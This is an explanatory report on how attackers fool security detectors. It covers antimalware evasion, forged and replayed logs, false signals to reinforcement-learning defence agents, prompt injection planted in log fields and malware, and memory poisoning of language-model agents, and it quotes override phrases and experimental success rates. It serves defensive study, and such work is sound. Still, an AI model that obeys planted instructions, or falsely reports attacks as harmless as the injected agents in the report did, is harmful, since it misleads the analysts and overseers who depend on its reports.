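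Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how serious the bypass was. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Skylight's method worked with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances and that the product had other protections, such as controls on memory and scripts.

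Both companies may have been right, since Skylight's percentages count misclassified files, and a computer's other protections, if switched on, might still have stopped a misclassified file. But the CERT Coordination Center thought the attack would take little effort at either success rate, and that even unskilled attackers could use it without rewriting their malware.

BlackBerry's fix added checks to the software that extracts features from a file, so that manipulated features would not affect the score. It also changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center dates the patch to 21 July, three days after publication. That was quick, given that Skylight had not told the company in advance (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*).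 On 7 September, however, Skylight Cyber wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable.

The CERT Coordination Center thought the features that remained after the patch were almost certainly enough for attackers to deceive the detector, and that Skylight's method of finding the weakness would probably work on other vendors' products. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. The Android results, published that November, suggest that file structure does little to hinder an attacker who knows the model.

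### When the computer's own records are false

In the attacks described so far, the detector received accurate information. The altered app did contain the calendar screens, and the guesses did arrive 34 minutes apart. An intruder who controls a host can falsify the information the detector receives.

Suppose an intruder has taken over a file server and copies 5,000 documents from it between 1 and 2 a.m. The server normally sends its records to the SIEM every minute. The simplest way to hide the copying is to drop records. The intruder could stop the server's sensor, or block only the records of copied files, which is harder to notice because the server still appears to be reporting.

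An intruder can also evade detection by delaying the records. If the server releases them gradually over the next day, a rule that counts copies by arrival time never finds 5,000 in one hour. A rule that uses the time written in each record can find them, but only if it rechecks the earlier hour, and by then the intruder has gained most of a day.

In a replay attack, an intruder sends the detector a server's records from an earlier, quiet night with new dates. A detector that compares activity with a baseline has nothing to flag, because the records describe real, ordinary activity on that server.

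The intruder can also forge records, such as a scheduled backup that would explain the copying, or an attack from a colleague's laptop that would lead analysts to investigate the wrong person. Outsiders can sometimes forge records too. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe log injection, in which an application writes a visitor's input into its log without cleaning it first, allowing the visitor to forge entries or cut them short.

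### Why silence looks like safety

Many detection rules count suspicious events. The count is zero both when nothing suspicious happened and when no records arrived. A system that does not distinguish these cases will treat a computer with a disabled sensor as one of the safest in the company. Records can also go missing without an attacker, as in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of two directory servers that sent no logs to the SIEM.

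Raising an alert for every computer that stops sending data would not solve the problem, because computers also stop for ordinary reasons. Suppose a company has 100,000 laptops, of which 100 are compromised, and intruders have stopped half of those from sending data. On a typical day, 5% of the clean laptops also send nothing because their owners have shut them or are on a plane. The company would get alerts for about 5,000 clean laptops and 50 that intruders had cut off.

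| | Compromised and silent | Clean and silent | Share of silent machines that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 laptops, 5% of clean ones silent | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 100,000 servers, 0.1% of clean ones silent | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Silent laptops are ten times as likely to be compromised as the average laptop, but 99% of them are fine, and no SOC could investigate 5,000 a day. Servers are meant to run all the time, so with the same number of intruders, one silent server in three is compromised. An intruder may therefore prefer to silence a laptop, or to keep a server sending replayed records. A dashboard that shows "no alerts" for both silent laptops and silent servers hides the difference in risk between them.

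### False signals to defence agents that learn by trial and error

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train software agents to defend a network. An agent of this kind, which is usually not a language model, tries actions in a simulated network and receives rewards or penalties. It gradually learns a policy, which determines the action it takes in each situation. Because the agent chooses actions, false signals can change the defensive response as well as the judgment about whether activity is malicious.

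*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) describes a direct way to do this. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* when its readings of the network are *s*. The agent normally chooses the action with the highest *Q*. Call that action *a\** when the readings are accurate. The attacker adds a set of false readings, δ, which make clean machines look compromised or compromised ones look clean:

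choose δ to minimise *Q*(*s* + δ, *a\**)

Suppose the agent correctly identifies a laptop as compromised, and rates isolating it at 8 and waiting at 3. If the attacker makes the laptop appear clean, the rating for isolating it may fall to 1, because the agent is penalized for cutting off a healthy machine. The agent then waits. The attacker can falsify readings from only some machines, and only a limited number at each step. Since the attacker doesn't know the agent's *Q*, they have to train a substitute using the part of the network they can see.

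In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) consider it unrealistic for attackers to falsify logs and traffic data directly. They argue that defenders can protect this data cryptographically, and that an attacker strong enough to rewrite it would have little need to start with the AI. The attacker they model instead controls some hosts and uses them to imitate ordinary users, for instance by sending files from one machine to another. It can also make real users' actions fail. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the defending agent receives accurate records of staged activity.

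The researchers, from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, tested this in a simulated network of ten machines, where an attacker tried to steal a valuable file. The agent received counts of events and failures on each machine, such as file transfers and remote logins, and could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network with fake files. It earned the highest reward for trapping the attacker in the decoy network and lost points for disturbing machines that were behaving properly.

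The best version of the agent learned to let the attacker steal a fake file when the attacker did not try to deceive it. Versions with other learning methods or settings let the same attacker take the real file most of the time. The researchers then retrained an agent against the deceptive attacker, using the best version's learning method and settings. It failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

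This attacker needs considerable access. Its software runs with high privileges on the compromised machines and can replace any program there, although the attacker cannot touch the switches or the system that controls the network. The deception took place during training, so the experiment is closer to poisoning than to evasion, and it does not show how an agent that had already learned a good policy would handle the same deception. But the agent trained against this attacker throughout and still did not learn to deal with it, so including such an attacker in the simulator may not be enough to prepare an agent for one.

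Burbano's *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* assumes an attacker with even more access, who has partly compromised the defence agent itself. Burbano analyses mathematically how far such an attacker can steer the defences, in order to find the components whose compromise would help an attacker most, so that defenders can protect those first. Pasquini and colleagues say the 2025 version of this work assumes that the attacker can alter or create logs and alerts at will.

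Even random false alerts can do serious damage. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tests defence agents in simulated attacks and measures their total reward, which is negative because attacks and responses both reduce it. A trained agent averaged about −6,500 when its alerts were accurate, compared with −81,000 for doing nothing. With a 1% rate of false alerts, its average fell to about −62,450, so it lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over doing nothing. A simple hand-written defender lost about as much, so the problem is not specific to learned policies. These errors were random, and an attacker who could choose them might need fewer to cause the same harm.

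The same researchers also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Without being told to avoid the sensors, it favoured a route through software vulnerabilities that took less time and had fewer observable steps, which may be why all the defenders did markedly worse against it. A defender trained with false alerts did best on average against this attacker, but did somewhat worse than the ordinary trained defender when alerts were accurate.

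These networks are small and simple compared with a company's. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses CAGE 2, one of the most popular test environments, which has 13 machines and gives the agent four bits of information about each, or 52 in all. A real SIEM receives far more, which gives an attacker more to falsify but also more records to keep consistent. Phillipe Austria wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) that organisations were still not using autonomous defence agents. The agents that SOCs have adopted since are mostly language models, so these experiments are better evidence of how false signals can mislead an automated defender than of how often this happens.

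### What deployed detectors face

A company's own network detector does not show outsiders its scores. An attacker may learn only that a connection has stopped working, perhaps days later, and not know whether a detector, an analyst or a routine restart was responsible. This makes it hard to improve an evasion step by step, as attackers in a laboratory usually can.

Antivirus software offers much less protection of this kind. An attacker can obtain a copy and study it in private for as long as they like, as Skylight did with Cylance. An evasion that works on that copy will probably work on every customer with the same version and settings. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to the risk for widely sold file detectors than for a detector that one company trained on its own traffic.

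A deployed detector is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Suppose a disguised file gets past the file detector 90% of the time, monitoring of the running program catches half of the remaining attacks, and a network detector catches half of the rest. The chance of getting past all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. An attacker who can try five times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, though each failure may alert the SOC.

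This calculation assumes that the three detectors fail independently. If two of them depend on records from the same host, an intruder who controls that host may be able to blind both. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised adding detection elsewhere, such as in the email server or web proxy through which a file arrives. Controlling the host doesn't give an intruder direct access to those systems.

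Scores on recorded data may not show how well a detector handles attackers who adapt to it. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that attackers can alter telemetry to make automated defences overreact. On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, their system caught 96.1% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems. But the attacks in the dataset predate the system, so the people who generated them could not adapt to it.

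## How can text in logs and files mislead a language-model analyst?

The detectors described so far turn a login or a file into measurements, but a language model reads the words themselves, some of which an attacker may have written. Suppose our password guesser types a sentence into the username box, claiming that the security team has approved these login attempts. The server rejects the login but records the sentence. When the agent later retrieves the record, the sentence enters the model's context, the single body of text that also holds the analyst's request and the agent's instructions. The model may then mistake it for a note from the security team.

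Text in any document can mislead a language model that reads it, but security logs are unusual because attackers create much of what they record. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out that an attacker needs no extra step to deliver the text, since a SOC records suspicious requests by design. A single request can carry both the attack and a message about how to interpret it.

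### An accurate record with a misleading message

Log injection, described earlier, is an older problem in which special characters in a visitor's input create false log entries. These entries can mislead a person, a SIEM rule or a language model. Programmers can prevent them by encoding the special characters, which keeps the input inside its own field.

A log record can be accurate and still carry an indirect prompt injection. If someone tries to log in with a username that contains instructions for the model, the log correctly records that username and the address it came from. Encoding the special characters doesn't solve the problem, because the words keep their meaning. The words don't affect a rule that counts failed logins, and an analyst who opens the record sees an odd username. But an analyst who reads only the model's summary may never see it.

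In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025), security consultant Tom Neaves showed that instructions planted in log fields can make a language model misreport the source of a logged event. He planted them in a browser's identification line, the username of a failed login to a Unix server, and the name fields of a failed Windows login. He instructed the model each time to report a different source address and not to mention the change, and each summary gave the false address. In the Windows case, the summary also named a payroll computer as the source, which could have led analysts to investigate the wrong machine.

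Neaves did not need a valid password, because even a failed login writes to the log. The documentation he found limited Windows usernames to 20 characters, but the log recorded all 120 characters he sent. He withheld the Windows case at first, then named Microsoft as the vendor in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* in January 2026. Microsoft had decided that the issue did not need immediate servicing. That decision is defensible for Windows itself, because Windows accurately recorded what it received and the error arose in the model's summary.

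These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it works, because Neaves published only one response to each message and did not name the models.

### Four kinds of message

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates for an outside attacker who can send traffic to the organisation's public services but has no account and cannot change a log once the SIEM has stored it. The attacker knows that a language model will read the log, but not how the SOC words its instructions to the model.

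The researchers generated 200 log records for each task, 120 of them malicious, covering attacks such as database injection, password guessing and scanning. They added a message to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious record and left the harmless ones alone. The messages were of four types:

- A direct command tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the event harmless.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from a SOC administrator or team lead who has already approved the activity.
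- Imitated structure makes the log appear to end early and adds what looks like a finished verdict.
- An obfuscated message resembles encoded or machine-generated text, to get past filters that look for keywords.

For each record, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then either labelled the event, summarised it or recommended a response. The researchers counted the manipulation as successful if the model labelled an attack harmless or advised doing nothing or not escalating. They also counted summaries that accepted the planted message, left out the attack or called the event harmless when the log contradicted this.

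They tested each combination of four message types and three tasks with four levels of defence, for 48 conditions in total. The first level pasted the log into the prompt with no defence. The second, structured prompting, put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The fourth, constrained output, kept the tags but dropped the filter and limited the model to fixed answers, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

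The table shows the success rate with no defence, followed by the rate with constrained output.

| Message | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Obfuscated message | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct commands never changed a label under any defence, probably because developers have trained models to resist that well-known trick. False claims of authority made the model label 82 of the 120 attacks harmless when it had no defence. The model labelled none of the same kinds of attack harmless when they carried a direct command, so it could evidently detect them, and the false claims changed its labels.

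Averaged over all tasks and message types, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. But half of the messages hardly worked even on an undefended model, so a sensible attacker would not use them. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average falls from about 50% to 23.5%. Even with constrained output, an attacker who knew the best message for each task would succeed against 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

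### Why summaries fail more often than labels

When a model writes a summary instead of picking a label from a short list, it has to choose which evidence to mention, how much weight to give it and how to express doubt. A planted message can influence any of these choices. One record in the experiment contained an obvious attempt at database injection, followed by text that imitated the end of the log and a harmless verdict. The model's summary described the record as routine application traffic.

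Most of the corrupted summaries were less blatant. Imitated structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries, but the researchers counted no explicit "benign" verdicts among them. These summaries left out the attack, played down its severity or concluded that nobody needed to act. A SOC that checked its assistant's summaries only for attacks explicitly labelled harmless would have missed nearly all of these failures.

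Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A label fails only if it calls an attack harmless, while a summary can fail by omitting the attack or through its tone, so the 96% and the 17% for the same type of message don't measure quite the same thing. The broader measure is probably the right one for a SOC, because an analyst who reads a summary that omits the attack has no more reason to investigate than one who sees the wrong label.

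Messages that falsely claimed authority worked best on labeling tasks, where the model has to accept or reject a claim that someone has approved the activity. Messages that imitated structure worked best on summaries, perhaps because a model asked to condense a document treats a verdict at the end as the document's conclusion.

### Why a restricted answer can still be wrong

Constrained output limits what the model can write after it has read the log, but it cannot correct a mistaken reading. Suppose our login agent can only block an address, request an investigation or take no action. If it has accepted the false note from the security team, it will choose "no action", and downstream software will accept that answer because it has the right form.

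For labels, constraining the output seems to have made false claims of authority more effective. They succeeded 15% of the time with structured prompting alone and 33% when the researchers also constrained the output. The researchers report a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points for the main results, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. They attribute it to the narrow choice of answers, which they say leaves the model less room to weigh the false claim against the other evidence, but they did not test this.

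The filter also had mixed results. Against summaries, it cut the success rate of imitated structure from 75% to 27%, but the success rate of direct commands rose from 5% to 15%. The filter may have removed some of the evidence along with the command. None of the four modes combined the filter with constrained output, so the experiment did not test whether they would work better together.

A test of forensic agents in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), a presentation at the Black Hat Asia security conference, gave much more encouraging results for structured answers. In the test, an intruder who controls a Windows computer plants text in a scheduled task, an entry that makes the computer run a program at set times. An agent investigating the computer collects the task through Velociraptor, a forensic tool. The planted text imitates the end of the tool's output, then adds a fake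 order from a security administrator to report no threat. This combines the two types of message that worked best in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

Nakajima tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, running each combination 50 times for a total of 800 trials. When the request set out the investigation's steps and required a strict answer format with reasons and a list of suspicious findings, the attack succeeded 12% of the time against one model and never against the other three. Less formal requests made some models far more vulnerable. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% when the request asked for a concise evaluation. With the most casual version, which asked for a quick look and a sentence or two, success rates ranged from 0% to 98% across the models.

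The two results are compatible if the content of the answer matters more than its format. Pandey and Bhujang limited the model to a label or a stock sentence. Nakajima's strict request made the model examine the tasks step by step and list its evidence, which may have kept it on the investigation. Nakajima changed the format and the instructions together, so the trials cannot show which of them helped. The models, logs and attacks also differed. Still, the same attack on the same agent can fail or succeed depending on how an analyst phrases a question, and few organisations control that phrasing.

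### Whether the model sees the message at all

The planted text also has to reach the model. A SOC assistant cannot read millions of records at once, so it searches for the most relevant ones and puts those into the model's context. *The blind sentinel*, an independent study from the Emerging Evaluations Project that has not been peer reviewed, tested five small open models on this kind of system. The planted text was meant to make a summary direct its readers to an attacker's email address, and it succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

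That average combines very different conditions. With ten records, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 50 records, the search still found the poisoned one in every run, but no model followed it. With 100, the search never selected it. A 0% success rate can therefore mean that the model did not follow the message or never received it, and a test can't distinguish the two unless it logs which records reached the model.

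More records seem to dilute the attacker's message, but an investigation narrows them down. When our agent looks into the failed logins, it searches for the address they came from, and the attacker generated every record that comes back. Repeating the message across several records had mixed effects. Among ten records, the attack's success rate fell to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise. Repetition raised the rate from 0% to 14% among 50 records and from 0% to 1.2% among 100.

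### How far the log experiments can be trusted

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested one model, GPT-4o mini, on synthetic logs. Real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting quirks that could help or hinder an attacker. GPT-4o mini was old and small when the paper appeared in May 2026, and larger models may resist these messages better. The model judged each record without tools. An agent that checks the staff laptops and finds a successful break-in has evidence against the false note, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written.

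Results of this kind also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research and compared it with the real model. The simulation predicted that direct commands would succeed against 92% of labels without defences, but the real figure was 0%. A SOC that tests its assistant only with direct commands may therefore conclude that the assistant is safe when other attacks could still succeed.

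The problem persists in newer models, but its extent varies widely. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that eight models told to fix faults carried out commands planted in cloud logs between 0% and 86.2% of the time, depending on the model. In August 2026, researchers from the security start-up Tenet reported nine successes in ten attempts against the coding agent Claude Code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and ten attempts are too few for a precise rate.

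### False evidence without an instruction

False evidence can mislead even an agent that ignores every planted instruction. Suppose an intruder on a server writes a log entry stating that an earlier malware alert has been resolved. If an agent believes the entry, it will close the case for what looks like a good reason. The false authority messages in *Poisoning the Watchtower* combined both methods, a false claim and a request for a verdict.

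*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to planted evidence in capture-the-flag security puzzles. Each puzzle is a small web application with a deliberate weakness. An agent that exploits the weakness finds a secret string, the flag, and submits it to a checking service. Puzzles suit such experiments because researchers can add misleading material without changing the weakness, the solution or the flag.

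Six models attempted 11 new puzzles, written so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Without traps, the models found 136 flags in 330 attempts, or 41%. GPT-5 did best with 32 out of 55, and no model solved every puzzle.

The researchers then ran the three strongest of the five models on their own machines, Gemma-4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, against 14 traps, one at a time. Some traps pointed to a fake administration page or a tempting backup file. Others confirmed a wrong result, presented a hint as authoritative or led to work that could not help. A few amounted to instructions, and others only stated something false. The published results cover the five puzzles that the models solved most often, because a trap cannot lower the score on a puzzle that no model solves. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5 only on these five puzzles, with the five traps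 that had hurt the other models most.

The most consistent effect was extra work. When an agent still found the flag, a trap typically added about 20 turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working out what to do). Successful attempts without traps mostly took 10 to 30 turns and 1,000 to 3,000 reasoning tokens, so a trap could double the effort. On a simple database puzzle, a false error page raised Gemma's average from about 10 turns to about 49, though Gemma still solved it every time.

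The traps reduced some models' solve rates more than others. Gemma kept almost all of its successes, while GPT-OSS lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes under traps that redirected the search, such as the fake administration page. DeepSeek fell between the two, and one fake example of a flag cut its score on a database puzzle from four out of five to two. GPT-5 also lost some successes, but it faced traps chosen for the damage they did to other models.

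Hidden markers on the decoys showed which attempts had followed them. DeepSeek followed decoys most often, in 57% of attempts, yet it solved 87% of those, about the same as the 85% it solved when it avoided them. GPT-OSS followed decoys in 47% of attempts. It solved only 28% of those, compared with 65% of the rest, and it spent a median of about 14 steps on the decoys, while the other two models spent about four. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that abandoning a false lead matters more than avoiding one. This is plausible, but an agent that is already stuck may also be more likely to try a decoy, so the decoys probably do not account for the whole difference in solve rates.

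### What puzzles leave out

The puzzles in *AgentLSD* may understate how often false evidence would lead an investigation to a wrong conclusion. The agents were breaking into websites with traps in their pages, and none of them had to decide whether an alert was real. They also knew that a flag existed and could check their answers, so an agent that submitted a fake flag learned that it was wrong and could carry on. An agent in a SOC that accepts a forged "resolved" entry gets no such correction. Many alerts really are harmless, so giving up early often looks like good judgement.

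Other features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect. The researchers did not warn the agents about deception, as a SOC could. They also did not test harmless text of the same length for comparison, so some of the extra effort may come from longer pages, though the traps were short. Each combination of model, puzzle and trap had only five attempts, and the paper reports no significance tests. The experiment could also understate the effect, because its traps were fixed in advance, while a real attacker could adjust them after seeing how an agent behaved.

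The extra work matters to a SOC even when the agent reaches the right verdict. If each investigation takes twice as many turns, an agent with a fixed total number of turns gets through half as many alerts. An attacker could therefore delay the defenders without changing any verdicts.

### Malware that speaks to the scanner

Attackers have already put instructions for AI tools in malicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program contained a command telling an AI analyser to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and the command failed with both. The program seemed half finished, and the researchers could only guess why its author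 had included the command.

On 30 November 2025, the security company Koi reported a malicious package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, that was disguised as a popular tool for checking programs. Once a developer installed it, it collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and sent them to the attacker. The code also contained an unused line with an instruction to the reader to forget everything and a claim that the package was legitimate and tested. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads since February 2024.

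Koi did not know whether the line had ever fooled a security tool, and the downloads are not evidence that it had. Another scanner had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package online and the warning did not carry over to later versions. That neglect is enough to explain how the package stayed online. Koi found the line because it had trained its own product to look for manipulation attempts, so the message helped expose the package.

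By June 2026, attackers had released a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, that began with text resembling material AI companies train their models to refuse. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that the text was meant to trigger the safety filter around the model so that the scanner would return no analysis, rather than to ask for a harmless verdict.

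The planted text prevented some systems from analyzing the file. Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's filter blocked it when a program called the model directly, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. In some of the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malware before the filter deleted its answer.

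A blocked analysis lets the file through only if the organisation treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen does not name a company where this happened. The mistake resembles the earlier example of a SIEM treating a computer that sends no data as safe, and the remedy is similar. A scanner that gets no answer should send the file to another tool or a person.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt from the same month. A program for stealing data from Macs, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence, contained 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as expired credentials, a full disk and repeated failures. An AI agent might mistake these for faults in its own session and abandon the analysis. The messages are closer to false evidence than to commands, because most of them describe a situation and leave the agent to draw the conclusion.

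The researchers did not report testing whether the text worked. They noted that none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file at the time, but those engines do not depend on a language model reading the messages, so this result does not show whether the text had any effect. Socket, another security company, has reported an npm package that combines planted instructions with large amounts of filler meant to overwhelm an AI scanner.

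These cases are a biased sample because researchers learn only about the messages that somebody noticed. A message that worked perfectly would leave a file marked as harmless and might never appear in a report. All of the cases also involve files, which an attacker can test in private against the same commercial models that defenders use. The evidence for logs comes from experiments and demonstrations. An outsider who plants a message in a log, for example through a username, usually cannot see the resulting summary.

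## How do false threat intelligence and poisoned memory mislead an agent?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text was in the record or file the model was examining. To judge the failed logins, our agent also reads threat reports, notes on past cases and the company's procedures. An attacker who gets a false entry into one of these collections can influence future investigations.

### Being retrieved and being believed

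As with logs, the model sees only the entries that a search retrieves. When a document enters the collection, a separate model called an embedder converts its text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedder later converts the agent's question *q* in the same way, and the system compares it with each stored text *d*:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ × ‖*E*(*d*)‖)

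*E* is the list of numbers for a text, treated as an arrow in space. The formula gives 1 when two arrows point in the same direction and a lower value as the angle between them grows. The system then copies the few closest matches into the model's context, next to the alert. The score measures only resemblance, so a false statement about an address can match a question about that address as well as a true statement.

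A planted entry therefore has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it at the right moment, and the model must believe it, in the sense of acting on it:

chance of harm = chance of retrieval × chance of belief once retrieved

If the system retrieves an entry in 90% of the relevant investigations and the model treats it as true in a quarter of those cases, the entry corrupts 22.5% of the relevant investigations.

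Retrieval may be the easier condition to meet in a SOC, because the agent searches for an address or file name that the attacker chose. Few other entries are likely to mention an obscure address, so the search will probably return the planted one.

### False threat reports in 2021

Anyone can publish a threat report. In 2021, researchers tested whether a language model could write convincing false ones. They further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Then they gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it write the rest. Given an opening about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, the model wrote that the group was Russian and based in Moscow.

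Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 samples, half of them real. They called the false samples true in 220 of 280 judgements (79%) and the real samples true in 206 of 280 (74%), so they could not tell the two apart. The result is less alarming because the researchers did not let them look anything up. An analyst can normally check where a hacking group comes from.

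The researchers also fed a false text about the SolarWinds hack, a breach at a maker of network-monitoring software, into a program that extracts facts from reports. The program stores the facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. When they queried the graph for the attackers' methods, it returned two real ones and two from the false text.

The false text got through the extraction step, but it did little damage. The invented methods were vague phrases such as "clicks an icon". The researchers did not measure whether the false text led any analyst or detector to make a worse decision. They also did not test the version most useful to an attacker, in which a report makes a chosen address or program look harmless, and left it for future work.

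This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The false samples that the professionals caught tended to contain language errors, which current models rarely make. But a current agent can compare a report with other sources if its designers have provided them. Later researchers have tested such agents directly, though with other kinds of stored text.

### Why poisoned memory outlasts the session

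Many agents keep a memory between sessions. When a session ends, the system saves a summary, some extracted facts or the whole record, and it retrieves whatever looks relevant before the next session. An ordinary prompt injection stops working when its session ends, because the model starts the next one with a fresh context. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false content into the memory, and the system retrieves it in later sessions. Unlike poisoned training data, this content doesn't change the model, so defenders who find it can delete it without retraining.

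How hard this is depends on who can write to the memory. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker who can add a few entries directly and who knows how the embedder works. The attacker also needs a short trigger phrase to appear in the user's request. The attack searches for a phrase that maximises the following quantity, where λ sets the balance between the two parts:

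distance of triggered requests from ordinary ones − λ × spread among triggered requests

The embedder then maps every request that contains the phrase to a distant region of the embedding space, where the only stored entries are the attacker's. The agent still retrieves ordinary entries for requests without the phrase.

Chen and colleagues tested this on three agents that used GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 models. They planted 20 entries among 23,000 for a driving agent, four among 10,000 for an agent that answered general questions, and two among 700 for one that handled health records. On average, 81% of triggered requests retrieved only planted entries, and 63% ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. The abstract's success rate of "> 80%" matches the retrieval figure. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

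Even the 63% may be too high. In one configuration of the health-records agent, the model took the planted action in fewer than 8% of the cases where it had retrieved the entries, yet the researchers counted a harmful outcome in 69% of tests. Without any attack, that agent answered only a third of requests correctly, so some of those outcomes may have been mistakes the attack didn't cause.

An attacker cannot usually put a phrase into someone else's request. A SOC may be an exception, because an agent investigating a failed login could copy the attacker-supplied username into its search. None of the three agents did this, so the experiment does not show how well a trigger in a username would work.

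### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that poisons an agent's memory without direct access to the memory store. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access to an agent whose users share one memory.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to fetch patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning, and the system saves the question with that reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example and follows it. By the end, the question no longer contains the claim, and the memory holds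 an ordinary question paired with corrupted reasoning. When a colleague later asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve that record.

Agents that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the corrupted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 98.9% on a shopping task.

However, the memories were small, starting with four records or none, and about a quarter of the questions that followed came from the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and the shopping task.

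SOC analysts have good reason to share a case memory, since one analyst's finding may explain another's alert. To use MINJA against that memory, an attacker would need a stolen analyst account or access to another agent that writes to it, such as one that answers staff questions.

### Tests on current agents

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, covers five memory systems and 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The attacker acts only once, in the first session, by adding text to one thing the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers tested a plain message and one that another language model had tuned for each memory system. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, with the plain message first and the tuned one second.

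| Memory system | Stored the message | Retrieved it in later tasks | Followed it once retrieved | Followed it, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% |

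The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the formula for the chance of harm. Graphiti stored nearly every message but seldom retrieved one, apparently because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the full text. Mem0 lost many messages at the start, perhaps because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. Tuning the messages helped the attacker mostly by making the agent more likely to follow them once retrieved. Messages tuned against Luna also worked on three other recent models.

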